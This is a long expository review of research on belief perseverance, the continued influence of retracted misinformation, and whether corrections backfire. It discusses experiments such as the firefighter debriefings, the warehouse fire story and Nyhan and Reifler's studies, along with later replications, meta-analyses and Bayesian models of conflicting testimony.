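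In the firefighter experiments, students who had written explanations of the cases kept more belief after the debriefing than students who hadn't. Both groups got the same debriefing, so these results also can't be fully explained by people failing to connect a denial to the claim it denies, which should have left both groups with about the same amount of belief.

### Explaining the opposite

If a belief survives because the arguments for it come to mind more easily, making people think of arguments for the other side should weaken it. A debriefing does not normally prompt people to think of those arguments. Anderson and colleagues assumed that people look for explanations when they meet something striking or unexpected, and a debriefing gives them nothing new to explain. One student who had read the bold cases warned the experimenters that "it will be impossible to convince anybody that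 the true relationship is negative", while students who had read the cautious cases were just as ready to believe the reverse.

Anderson and colleagues proposed two remedies in 1980. People could explain the opposite relationship after the debriefing, a method that became known as counter-explanation, or they could think of reasons for both relationships before seeing any evidence. Anderson found in 1982 that both remedies reduced perseverance. Siebert and Siebert also cite Anderson and Sechler (1986) and Lord and colleagues as evidence that counter-explanation works.

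Counter-explanation has an advantage over most corrections as a test of the causal account. People who are given facts or arguments by an experimenter may change their minds because they have learned something. But people who have to produce the arguments themselves learn nothing new about firefighters, so any change must come from thinking about what they already knew. The instruction could still act as a hint, since a person who has to argue for the opposite view may conclude that the experimenter thinks it is true.

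### Counter-arguments and warnings about the bias

Siebert and Siebert compared counter-explanation with two other remedies in their 2023 study. They recruited 366 people aged 18 to 35, most of them in Britain, and used the firefighter question again. Participants read a page and a half about a study, with two case histories, which suggested that risk-takers make better firefighters. The researchers then told them that the study and the case histories were invented. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means no relationship, average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55 after the reading and fell to 5.10 after the retraction, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

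Participants then received one of four treatments. The counter-explanation group was asked to write at least three arguments for the opposite view, with one example to help them. A second group received what Siebert and Siebert call counter-speech: they read three ready-made arguments for the opposite view and thought about them. The awareness-training group was given a description of belief perseverance, an everyday example and a warning against it. The control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire about decision-making.

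The analysis covered only the 251 people who showed perseverance, meaning their opinion was at least 0.2 points above its starting level both after the article and after the retraction.

| Group | People | At the start | After the article | After the retraction | After the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-explanation | 61 | 4.01 | 5.70 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Counter-speech | 60 | 3.99 | 5.60 | 5.40 | 3.87 |
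| Awareness training | 65 | 3.97 | 5.83 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Unrelated questionnaire | 65 | 4.06 | 5.55 | 5.27 | 5.25 |

Counter-speech lowered opinion to slightly below its starting level. Counter-explanation and awareness training each lowered it by a little more than half a point, leaving it about three-quarters of a point too high. The questionnaire did not change opinion.

Counter-speech was clearly the best remedy, but its success is little evidence of why the belief had persisted. The three arguments for the opposite view could have hidden any remaining effect of the false article, as could the fact-check that Clayton and colleagues used. Results from a group who read only the three arguments would have shown whether this happened.

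Awareness training contained no arguments about firefighters, so it could not have worked by supplying reasons for the opposite view. Like the process debriefing of 1975, it explained the bias to people who might be showing it. In this study it did about as well as counter-explanation, which is weak evidence against the causal account. If perseverance depends on the arguments people can think of, three arguments for the other side should have helped more than a general warning.

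Siebert and Siebert suggest that some participants may not have made the effort to think of counter-arguments, or may have found it difficult. This remains a guess, because they did not measure effort or the arguments available to each person. The two remedies may also have performed alike because all three treatments began by repeating that the study was invented. The control group got no such reminder, so hearing the retraction twice could explain some or all of the half-point improvement. The awareness text also told people that the invented study should not influence their opinion, which made it fairly obvious what answer the researchers hoped for.

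The evidence that counter-explanation and awareness training worked at all is also weaker than the table suggests. Siebert and Siebert regularly checked the size of the effect while collecting data, which can make chance results look real. Their threshold for significance was a p-value of 0.017, and the two remedies had p-values of 0.017 and 0.013. The p-value for counter-speech was so far below the threshold that the repeated checking hardly matters.

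Selecting people by their scores causes the same problem as in Siebert and Siebert's 2024 study of remote work, where an unusually low first answer could look like perseverance. The selected groups started at about 4.0, compared with 4.26 for the full sample, and their true starting opinions were probably somewhat higher than the table shows. This should affect all four groups about equally, so the remedies can still be compared. But people in the counter-explanation and awareness groups may have been closer to their original opinions than they appear, and counter-speech may have pushed people further past theirs.

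Siebert and Siebert still recommend awareness training when effort must be kept low, because the same text can be used against any falsehood, while counter-speech needs new arguments for each subject. It is unknown whether either remedy would work as well on a subject that people care about. Few participants are likely to have had firm opinions about firefighters. Half of them finished the whole study in about 23 minutes or less, whereas newspaper readers have often believed a false report for days or weeks before they learn that it was wrong.

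## Experiments with retracted news reports

In laboratory studies, experimenters usually retract a false news report within a few minutes of presenting it. Most experiments on the continued influence effect follow a design that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert made standard in a 1994 article, using a story about a warehouse fire that Wilkes and Leatherbarrow had used in 1988. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) had already reported two experiments with the same story.

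### The warehouse fire

In the first experiment, 61 students read thirteen short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse. According to an early message, a short circuit in the wiring of a closet caused the fire. In the next, a police investigator passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. Later messages describe oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Near the end, the investigator says that the closet had been empty. Instead of this retraction, one group read that two firefighters had left the hospital.

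The students summarized the story, spent ten minutes on something else and then answered a questionnaire. Ten questions required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the answers that relied on paint, gas or careless storage. Students who got no retraction gave 3.88 such answers on average, compared with 3.40 for students who got the retraction. The difference was not statistically significant, although 80% of the students who got the retraction could recall it.

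A third group read from the start that the closet was empty. Their story mentioned paint and gas cylinders only as goods sold in a shop across the street. These students averaged just 1.13 answers of this kind, although 80% of them remembered what the shop sold. Students therefore used paint and gas in their answers when the story had made these materials part of the explanation for the fire, and merely having them in mind was not enough.

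### Replacing the false cause with another one

The second experiment, with 81 students, tested whether a retraction works better when it comes with a different cause for the fire. Just after the retraction, some students read that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and several emptied steel drums.

| Average number of answers | Paint and gas, no retraction | Retraction only | Retraction and signs of arson | Signs of arson, paint and gas never mentioned |
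|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferences about paint and gas | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Inferences about arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct mentions of paint and gas | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone again had almost no effect. Adding signs of arson to the retraction reduced inferences about paint and gas to 2.60, only half an answer above the level of students who had never heard of them. But students still mentioned the paint and gas directly about as often as if nobody had withdrawn the claim.

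Johnson and Seifert concluded that a retraction works better when it supplies an alternative explanation. The experiment can't show how much the retraction contributed to the improvement, because no group read about the paint, the gas and the rags without a retraction. Gasoline-soaked rags are good evidence of arson, and they might have drawn attention away from the closet even if readers still believed it was full of paint.

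The story also gives readers some reason to doubt the retraction. The warehouse held paper, envelopes, school supplies and photocopiers, which don't obviously account for explosions. A reader who learns that the closet was empty still has to explain the explosions, and the paint and gas would explain them well.

### The size of the effect

Across many experiments, retractions work much better than they did in the warehouse story. Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections do not entirely eliminate the effect of a falsehood. But the average remaining effect was a correlation of only 0.05 in size, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in people's answers and was barely statistically significant.

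Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fit the audience's worldview, and came from the source of the falsehood. They worked less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, or when the correction was delayed.

More recently, researchers have disagreed about how to calculate such averages. In 2023, Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin published a meta-analysis of corrections to misinformation about science, with an average "debunking effect" close to zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that Chan and Albarracin had combined the difference between corrected and uncorrected people with the difference between corrected people and people who never saw the falsehood. Chan and Albarracin had given the second difference a negative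 sign before averaging the two.

Suppose people who never saw a false claim rate it 5 on average, uncorrected people rate it 8, and corrected people rate it 6.5. The correction removed 1.5 points and left 1.5, so pooling the two differences gives an effect of zero, even though the correction removed half of the claim's influence. In their reply to the Butler article, Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended the pooling but also reported the difference between corrected and uncorrected people separately. Corrections moved beliefs by 0.39 standard deviations, a modest but clear effect.

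They also found signs of selective publication. Results showing that corrections didn't work seemed to be missing from the published studies, as did results showing that little of the misinformation's influence remained after a correction. If so, published experiments overstate both how much corrections help and how large the continued influence effect is. Only 28% of the experiments in their collection measured both.

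### Forgetting the retraction and refusing to believe it

Psychologists have two main explanations based on memory. According to the model-updating account, readers build a mental model of the event in which the paint and gas explain the explosions. Removing them leaves a gap, and people prefer a complete but wrong model to a correct but incomplete one. According to the retrieval account, readers store both the claim and its retraction in memory, but sometimes retrieve only the claim when asked about the fire.

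The success of the replacement cause supports the model-updating account, since arson fills the gap left by the retracted cause. Simple forgetting can't explain the warehouse results, because 95% of the students in the second experiment who got only a retraction could recall it. A weaker form of the retrieval account is still possible, because someone who can recall the retraction when asked about corrections may not think of it when asked about explosions.

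Both accounts depend on readers accepting the retraction. Guillory and Geraci found in 2010 that most of their participants thought the retraction corrected a mistake, but a substantial minority suspected a cover-up, and these people relied more on the original claim. O'Rear and Radvansky found evidence in 2020 that the effect may occur only in people who don't believe the retraction.

Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, tested whether people keep relying on retracted claims because they don't believe the retractions. The study used several short news stories, including one that blamed a mining company for the death of a river's fish. They had people rate possible sources for each retraction, such as a mine employee or a biologist from the water department, so they could vary honesty and expertise separately. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect. People who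 believed a retraction less relied more on the original claim. But a substantial continued influence effect remained even for retractions that participants rated as highly credible. Disbelief therefore seems to explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

The 2025 preprint *To be continued* describes six experiments, with 1,446 participants in total, that compared memory failure with reasoning and motives as explanations for why people keep using retracted claims. Participants often used the false claim in their answers even when they recognized it as misleading, which neither forgetting nor disbelief in the retraction easily explains. When asked why, they cited the claim's relevance and how much it explained. After a debriefing, use of the claim declined most among the people who had identified it as misleading.

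These people may have been treating the questions as a comprehension exercise. Someone asked what could have caused an explosion in a story may give the only cause the story suggests, without believing it. People's later explanations of their answers are uncertain evidence of their actual reasons, but a result from the first warehouse experiment fits this interpretation. About 65% of the students directly mentioned the paint or gas at least once without adding that the report had been withdrawn, but only 13% named them when asked outright what was responsible for the fire. Disbelief doesn't account for all of that difference, since the story had also attributed the fire to the wiring.

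### Report and retraction as conflicting testimony

Connor Desai, Pilditch and Madsen (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, questioned whether the effect is an error. They treated the report and the retraction as statements from two witnesses who contradict each other. A sensible listener weighs each witness by reliability and need not believe the second over the first.

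Suppose you give a claim a probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Then a source that is right 80% of the time asserts it. It would do so 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false, so the assertion multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds are now 4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.8.

An independent source that is right 60% of the time then denies the claim. It would deny a true claim 40% of the time and a false one 60% of the time, so the denial multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. This lowers them from 4 to 1 to 8 to 3, a probability of about 0.73. A researcher who compared you with someone who had heard neither statement would find a continued influence effect of 23 percentage points, even though you made no mistake.

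The result depends on the second source:

- If it is right 80% of the time, its denial divides the odds by 4, and the probability returns to 0.5.
- If it is right 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 0.31, below where it started.
- If it would deny the claim whether or not the claim was true, its denial is worthless and the probability stays at 0.8.

The last case fits Ecker and Antonio's finding that retractions from untrustworthy sources have no effect. A company accused of poisoning a river will probably deny it whether or not it is guilty. The model also implies that an honest expert should be more persuasive than an honest amateur, but Ecker and Antonio found that expertise made no difference. Walter and Tukachinsky also did not find a significant effect of the retracting person's credibility on a retraction's success.

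Connor Desai and colleagues used a more complicated model. In it, a contradiction also lowers the listener's trust in the sources, and the second source may know what the first one said, so the two statements are not independent. They tested the model on 101 people, as described in an earlier account of the work, *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, 2019). Participants read four short news reports, such as one in which a police officer gives the cause of a car accident. They also estimated how reliable each source was and how likely it was to make a false statement in various circumstances. The researchers used these estimates to calculate what the participants ought to believe after a retraction.

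On average, the participants' own assumptions implied that they should keep some belief in the original claim after the retraction. Their ratings of agreement with statements about the event showed that they did keep some. But when asked directly how probable the claim was, they gave answers below the starting level the researchers had calculated, although under the model their answers should have stayed above it. By that measure, they gave up too much of the belief. The starting level is uncertain, because the researchers inferred it from a different group's answers.

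The participants lowered their trust in sources after a contradiction, as the model requires, but by about the same amount for both sources. Under the model, the second source should have lost more trust. Connor Desai and colleagues also found that very few participants carried out the full calculation their own assumptions required. The model is therefore better evidence that keeping some belief can be reasonable than that people keep it for this reason.

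### Whether it matters when people learn about the sources

If a reader reasons about reliability, learning that a witness is a known liar should count as much at the end of an article as at the beginning. On the model-updating account, it should count less at the end, because the reader has already built her model of the event.

*Determinants of Source-Credibility Effects in the Continued Influence of Information*, by Hey, Schaper and Bayen, compared learning about the sources before reading a statement and its retraction with learning about them afterward, in a study of 432 people. When participants learned about the sources first, a more credible original source increased the continued influence effect and a more credible source for the retraction reduced it, both of which fit the testimony model. When they learned about the sources afterward, credibility had no effect in either direction,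 which the model does not predict.

People may therefore judge sources sensibly while reading but fail to revise their conclusions afterwards. In a follow-up with 435 people, Hey and colleagues directly assessed participants' mental models of the event to test whether credibility affects judgments by changing those models. They again reported evidence for the model-updating account.

Greta Arancia Sanna and David Lagnado obtained results more favorable to the testimony model. In their four experiments, summarized in the Usher Institute's *Belief updating in the face of misinformation* (2025), participants discounted a claim when the person correcting it seemed more reliable than the person who had made it, and showed the continued influence effect when the corrector seemed less reliable.

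Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025), in *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, told 200 Americans that one prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe, and then that a second prosecutor had denied it. Belief in the bribe rose by about eight points on a 100-point scale after the accusation and returned to its starting level after the denial, whether or not the participants shared the politician's party. The simple model predicts this result for two equally reliable sources.

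The accusation raised belief by only eight points, less than each participant's own estimates implied it should. Because the rise was so small, the experiment would have had difficulty detecting a small effect that remained after the retraction. Sanna and colleagues also asked the same question three times, which may have drawn attention to the most recent statement.

### How a debriefing differs from a retraction

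The testimony model provides much less justification for keeping a belief after a debriefing than after a retraction. The police investigator in the warehouse story passed on what others had told him about the paint and later passed on something different, so a reader may wonder which message was mistaken. The experimenter in the suicide-note study made up the scores himself, so he knew they were false.

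A participant who believes the experimenter's confession learns that she would have heard the same score whether she was good or bad at the task. The score therefore multiplies the odds that she is good at it by exactly 1, and her belief should return to what it was before she heard the score. Doubts about the confession would change this, but the students in Anderson and colleagues' firefighter study voiced none, so differences in reliability are unlikely to explain why their beliefs survived.

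A debriefing only undermines the evidence, but in the second message the investigator also rebuts the claim by saying that the closet was empty. Readers who trust this message should think paint was less likely to be involved than people who know nothing about the closet would. That is why Johnson and Seifert's comparison groups read from the start that the closet was empty.

### Accusations that leave little behind

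When the false claim is about a person rather than an event, it often has little or no lasting effect. Greitemeyer and Sagioglou (2015), in *Does Exonerating an Accused Researcher Restore the Researcher's Credibility?*, told 358 people about Robert Miller, an invented psychologist who had supposedly found that sweet food makes people more attracted to the opposite sex. Some also read that his university's ethics committee had demanded that his article be retracted. Participants rated his trustworthiness, his findings and whether he deserved further funding on a scale from −5 to 5.

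People who had read the accusation gave him an average of 0.38. After learning that it was false and that the article would stand, they gave him 2.47, slightly more than the 2.27 from people who had read about the article but never heard the accusation. A group that read the accusation but not the exoneration stayed at 0.27. An earlier study with 185 people and a real researcher had a similar result, although its comparison group was less suitable because it had not read about the article.

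Greitemeyer and Sagioglou had expected the exoneration to work only partly. They suggested that it worked better because participants trusted it, the accusation of reporting "inconclusive data" was vague, and people outside universities may not have thought of reasons why a researcher would cheat. The last suggestion fits the causal account of perseverance. The exoneration could also have hidden some remaining suspicion, because learning that an investigation had confirmed none of the allegations may have improved participants' opinion of the researcher.

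Other experiments on impressions of people have mostly found the same thing. In a study by Ecker and Rodricks, participants read that a student had slapped his girlfriend, and their opinion of him recovered fully after a retraction. The model-updating account may explain this, because a person's unrelated actions don't form a story, so removing one leaves no gap.

Mickelberg and colleagues tried to create such a gap in experiments about a man called John. Participants who read that John had slept with his best friend's wife also read that he and his own wife had seen a marriage therapist, which the affair would explain. In earlier work with similar pairs of statements, the researchers had found no lasting effect, but they had asked for a new rating after each statement, which could have made the retraction more prominent. This time they asked only once, at the end, and the effect still appeared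 in only one of three experiments. Linking the false claim to one other fact is evidently not enough to produce the effect reliably.

Whether the claim fits what people already think may matter more. In another study, Mickelberg and colleagues found that a mistaken diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression still lowered people's opinion of a patient after it was retracted, perhaps because it matched existing prejudices about mental illness. Emily Thorson found that a false allegation that an invented political candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon did lasting damage, but only among participants who supported the opposing party.

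## Survey experiments on whether corrections backfire

Thorson's result suggests that party loyalty can limit what a retraction achieves. In *When Corrections Fail*, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010) reported that some corrections even strengthened the beliefs they were meant to correct. People came to cite this backfire effect often as a reason not to correct misinformation at all.

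### Weapons, taxes and stem cells

The participants were students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest, who read mock news articles online. Each article quoted a politician's statement that encouraged a common misperception. Some students, chosen at random, read a version that also included a paragraph of corrective facts. All the students then rated their agreement with the misperception on a scale from 1 to 5.

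In the first experiment, in fall 2005, 130 students read about a speech in which President Bush warned that Saddam Hussein might have passed weapons to terrorists. The correction described a CIA report that concluded Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons and no program to make them when the United States invaded in 2003. In spring 2006, Nyhan and Reifler tested the weapons claim again with a new group of 197 students, along with the claims that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue and that he had banned stem cell research. Bush had only restricted federal funding for the research.

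| Corrected claim | Conservatives | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had banned weapons (2005) | Agreement rose from 32% to 64% | Agreement fell from 22% to 13% |
| Iraq had banned weapons (2006) | Belief fell | No clear change among liberals |
| Tax cuts increased revenue | Agreement rose from 36% to 67% | Agreement fell from 31% to 28% |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Belief fell | Belief fell among centrists, with no reliable change among liberals |

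Another correction addressed a claim in a Michael Moore film about the motive for the war in Afghanistan, and it had no significant effects. In all, two of the five corrections backfired, both among conservatives.

The weapons result reversed within months. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that this was because conservatives had come to care less about the war, or because the Bush administration had stopped using the weapons to justify it. They also looked at the 34 students who called Iraq the country's most important problem. The correction did not work for the conservatives in this group. Their belief appeared to increase, but only eight of the students were right of center, and the increase was not statistically significant.

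The two experiments also asked different questions. In 2005, students judged a statement that Iraq had the weapons and that Saddam had been able to hide or destroy them just before American troops arrived. The 2006 statement left out the claim that he hid or destroyed them. A conservative who was sure about the weapons may have had no opinion on whether Saddam hid them until the correction gave her something to explain. She could then agree more with the whole 2005 statement without becoming any surer that the weapons had existed. Nyhan and Reifler thought the simpler wording might have left less room for counterargument.

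The tax correction showed that revenue fell after the cuts, but a reader could accept this and still think that revenue would have fallen further without them. That might explain why the correction failed to persuade conservatives, but not why it would make them more convinced.

Nyhan and Reifler thought corrections backfired because people argue silently against unwelcome information and end up with more arguments for their side than they had before. This resembles the available-arguments explanation of perseverance, except that the correction itself prompts people to think of the arguments. Distrust of the news outlet did not seem to be the reason. In 2006, they attributed some articles to the New York Times and others to Fox News, and the label made no significant difference.

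However, the 2005 experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the jump from 32% to 64% depended on the answers of a handful of people. The difference between conservatives and others was statistically significant, but significant results from such small groups tend to exaggerate the real effect.

### Larger tests with the same kind of correction

The largest attempt to find backfire was Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter's *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019). Wood and Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,000 people, on issues expected to provoke ideological resistance, according to Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer's review *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (2020). They corrected claims on 52 issues, and none of the corrections backfired. An earlier version of the work covered 36 issues and found one backfire, as Guess and Coppock (2020) note in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information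 Cause Backlash?* One in 36 could easily be chance.

Wood and Porter found that, on about 80% of the issues, how far people shifted their beliefs after a correction still varied with their political views. They told Poynter, a journalism institute, in 2016 that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side, but that people of all views were generally willing to move "at least some of the way" with the facts.

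Vaccine experiments had seemed to show corrections backfiring, usually by making people less willing to vaccinate. The Boston broadcaster GBH (2014) reported a study in which Nyhan and Reifler corrected the myth that the flu vaccine can cause flu. Belief in the myth declined, but people who worried about side effects became less likely to say they would get the vaccine. This is not a backfire effect as defined for political claims, because the correction reduced the belief it targeted. Someone with several objections to a vaccine may give up one but, having had to think about the subject, remember the others. Haglin repeated the experiment in 2017 with the same methods and questions and found no sign of even this weaker effect.

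Guess and Coppock ran three experiments in which they gave people evidence or arguments for one side of an issue and checked whether those who already disagreed with that side moved further away from it.

The first experiment used a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, soon after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Participants saw graphs from an invented academic article suggesting that gun control either reduced or increased deaths and assaults. A control group saw no graphs. Most of the effects were close to zero. The clearest effect was the opposite of what the backfire hypothesis predicts. Among people who favored stricter gun laws, the graphs unfavorable to gun control reduced support for those laws by seven or eight percentage points.

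The second experiment used videos about the minimum wage and had 1,169 participants (the corrected count in the article's *Errata*). Compared with people who saw one video from each side, supporters of a higher minimum wage who saw two videos against it proposed a minimum wage $1.70 an hour lower. Opponents who saw two videos in favor proposed one 60 cents higher, but this difference was only weakly significant. A third experiment concerned the death penalty.

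Across all three experiments, 23 of the 24 main estimates were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. These estimates are weaker evidence than 24 separate experiments would be, because the same people answered more than one question. Averages can also hide a few people who moved away from the information. Guess and Coppock looked for such people with a statistical model that used everything they had measured about each participant, and found nobody whose predicted response was reliably in the opposite direction. They allowed that backfire might still happen where opponents insult one another, which is hard to reproduce in a survey.

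### Fact-checking a candidate during his campaign

Participants in these tests may not have cared enough to resist. To address this objection, Nyhan and Reifler joined Wood and Porter for two experiments during the 2016 presidential campaign. In *Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously?*, Nyhan, Porter and colleagues (2019) first tested Donald Trump's suggestion, in his speech accepting the Republican nomination, that crime was rising steeply. They surveyed 1,203 people through a polling company and 2,983 through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

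One group read about birdwatching, and another read an article about Trump's speech. Three more groups read the same article with a fact-check citing FBI figures that showed a long fall in violent crime. For two of these groups, the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman, Paul Manafort, dismissing the figures. In one of those two versions, he also said the FBI could not be trusted.

In the polling company's sample, Trump supporters' average belief that crime had risen was 4.17 on a five-point scale, whether they had read about birdwatching or the speech. It was 3.31 among those who read the fact-check. Manafort's counterarguments weakened the fact-check's effect, but the two groups that read them still averaged 3.62 and 3.65, closer to the facts than supporters who saw no fact-check.

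Trump supporters who read the article with the fact-check rated it as less fair, and had less confidence in the crime statistics, than those who read the speech without a correction. They still learned from the fact-check, so people can evidently distrust a source and learn from it anyway. A researcher who measured only the distrust would have wrongly concluded that they had rejected the correction.

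The second experiment took place on the night of the first presidential debate. Participants read Trump's claim that thousands of jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio. Half then read that unemployment had fallen in both states and that each had gained 70,000 jobs over the past year. Belief that unemployment had increased fell by 0.54 points on a five-point scale among Trump supporters, and by 0.34 among Hillary Clinton's.

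The fact-check did not reliably change how much people liked Trump in either experiment. Five days after the debate, his supporters who had read the fact-check were somewhat less likely to think he had won, but no less likely to plan to vote for him. Treating this unchanged support as belief perseverance would be a mistake, because voters can have many reasons for preferring a candidate, and few choose one because of the unemployment rate in Ohio. The fact-check would have removed the basis of someone's support only if that support had depended on the false claim, and the experiments did not establish that anyone's did.

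### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who had run the suicide-note experiments, worked with Charles Lord on a 1979 study that encouraged researchers to expect corrections to backfire. They showed students who supported or opposed the death penalty the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. Afterwards, supporters said they were more in favor of it than before, and opponents said they were more against it, so the evidence seemed to have pushed the two sides further apart.

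Psychologists call this result attitude polarization. It differs from both perseverance and backfire because nobody discredited the evidence, and each student had read something that supported her side. Students who found fault with the unwelcome study and accepted the welcome one would end up with more support for their own view than they had before.

Guess and Coppock adapted the original materials for their third experiment. They got them from Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao, who had published a replication in 1996. Guess and Coppock recruited people with clear views on the death penalty and gave each of them two invented research reports. Each report found that the death penalty reduced crime, that it increased crime, or that the data were inconclusive. According to the *Errata*, there were 686 participants, including 287 supporters, 395 opponents and four who were unclassified.

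Comparing two of the six combinations of reports directly tests polarization. If mixed evidence drives people apart, supporters who read one report on each side should be more in favor of the death penalty than supporters who read two inconclusive reports, and opponents should be more against it. Supporters who read the mixed pair were 0.19 points more in favor on a seven-point scale, but opponents were also more in favor, by 0.06 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. Opponents who read the mixed pair were also 0.30 points more inclined to think that the death penalty reduces crime, a significant difference in the opposite direction from polarization.

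One-sided evidence moved supporters and opponents of the death penalty in the same direction. In both groups, people who read two favorable reports rated its power to deter crime about one point higher than people who read two unfavorable ones. The effect on support for the death penalty was smaller, about 0.7 points among supporters and 0.2 among opponents. This makes sense because many people oppose the death penalty for reasons unrelated to deterrence.

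The students in 1979 described how their own views had changed, whereas Guess and Coppock compared the answers of groups that had read different reports. People may feel that an argument has strengthened their convictions even when their answers hardly differ from anyone else's. The new results show only that biased judgment is usually too weak to reverse the effect of evidence. People may still judge the evidence unfairly.

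### Repeating a myth in order to correct it

Corrections could also backfire when political loyalty plays no part, because a correction such as "the flu vaccine does not cause flu" repeats the myth. People may later find the claim familiar but forget being told it was false.

The best-known evidence for this familiarity backfire effect comes from an unpublished study of a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. People who read the flyer reported less favorable attitudes to vaccination than people who did not. Readers were mistaking myths for facts within half an hour, according to an account of how the story reached the press that the economist and writer Jason Collins quotes in *Is there a “backfire effect”?* Kenzie Cameron and others later failed to replicate the flyer study. The original result might not have been due to familiarity, since vaccines are also a political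 subject.

Familiarity should matter most when people have never heard the myth and a correction introduces them to it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) reports experiments comparing people who saw only a fact-check with people who saw nothing. The first experiment showed a small backfire effect after a week. Further experiments, including a preregistered replication attempt, generally did not.

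*Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) reports another failed attempt to reproduce a backfire effect, this one from a 2017 experiment with a list of vaccine myths and facts that had seemed to backfire. The new study used several questions for each belief and tested people again after a week. One group saw only the myths, labelled as myths, which should have made backfire more likely because they had no facts to remember instead.

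Repeating the myth may even make a correction more effective. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' review cites several experiments in which people revised their beliefs more when the false claim appeared just before the correction, perhaps because they noticed the conflict. Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, however, found no significant difference between corrections that repeated the myth and those that didn't.

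Repetition can still make people believe a false claim more, even though familiarity backfire is weak. In a 2018 study, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand found that seeing a false headline once increased belief in it by about as much as a "disputed by third-party fact-checkers" tag reduced it. The tag would therefore cancel only about one earlier exposure. If someone had seen the headline several times, the tag could lower her belief in it and still leave that belief higher than if she had never seen the headline.

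A denial can also raise belief because people distrust whoever issues it. In an experiment from *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023), people read a correction of a claim that was new to them, about the cause of a government deficit. When the researchers made readers skeptical of the correction, more of them relied on the denied claim in their written answers. One wrote that since "they" said the deficit was not due to a sports arena, "it is probably due to the sports arena". The experiment found no backfire on rating scales.

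That reader's reasoning can be sound. Suppose a government has a 90% chance of denying that the arena caused the deficit if it did, and a 60% chance if it didn't. A denial then multiplies the odds that the arena was responsible by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so someone who began with a probability of 0.5 should raise it to 0.6. Under the testimony model of retractions, a denial can therefore backfire, but only if the source is more likely to deny a true accusation than a false one.

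### How an unreliable question can produce backfire

Swire-Thompson and colleagues thought that some reported backfire effects might be measurement errors. People's ratings of the same belief vary from one time to the next, and they vary more when the question is less reliable. Suppose a woman's belief in a claim is really 4 out of 10, but she happens to answer 2 the first time. A correction lowers her belief to 3, and she answers 3. Her recorded rating has risen by one point even though her belief has fallen by one.

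This is an example of regression to the mean, in which people with unusually low first answers tend to give higher ones later, whatever happens in between. The 2020 review illustrates it with simulated data in which a correction lowers everyone's score by 2.5 points. The correction appears to backfire for few people when the first and second answers have a correlation of 0.85, but for many more of those who started low when the correlation is 0.40.

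Researchers can reduce the problem by asking several questions about each belief and averaging the answers. The review found backfire effects in 37% of measures with a single question and 8% of those with more than one. This comparison is only suggestive, because studies with a single question may also have differed in their subjects or sample sizes, and the two kinds of measure together produced fewer than twenty backfire effects.

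Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) later tested the explanation directly in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*. They asked 388 people in one experiment and 532 in another to rate 21 false claims. Some claims were politically charged, such as one about why women earn less than men. Others were trivial, such as the claim that Marmite, a British yeast spread, is mostly meat. Half the participants read a correction after each rating, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later.

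Some people believed a claim more after it was corrected, but for every claim, this was no more common than among people who had received no correction. Claims with less reliable ratings appeared to backfire more often, with correlations between reliability and backfire of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. Apparent backfire was not related to how important people thought a claim was or how strongly they had believed it, although the political explanation predicts both relationships. Claims that were newer to people appeared to backfire more often, but this did not consistently hold once the researchers accounted for reliability.

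Regression to the mean cannot explain Nyhan and Reifler's original results. They compared randomly formed groups and measured each student's belief only once, so nobody's low first answer could have risen on a second measurement. Unreliable answers could still have increased the chance differences between their small groups. They used one question for each misperception, so a few conservatives answering carelessly could have changed the result considerably.

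### How long corrections last

Nyhan's 2021 article *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* rejects what once seemed a natural explanation for why these beliefs last. Corrections may instead work at first and then wear off, as people who accepted them drift back towards their old view. Swire-Thompson and colleagues call this "belief regression".

Few of the experiments followed people long enough to measure how long the effects last. Guess and Coppock questioned participants in two of their experiments again at least ten days later, and the effects had shrunk somewhat but were still present. In the 2022 study of 21 false claims, the corrected group still believed the claims less than the uncorrected group after three weeks. That study took no measurement right after the corrections, so it cannot show how much their effect had already faded. The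 effects of corrections do not generally vanish within days, but there is no reliable figure for how much remains after months, when people may have heard the false claim many more times.

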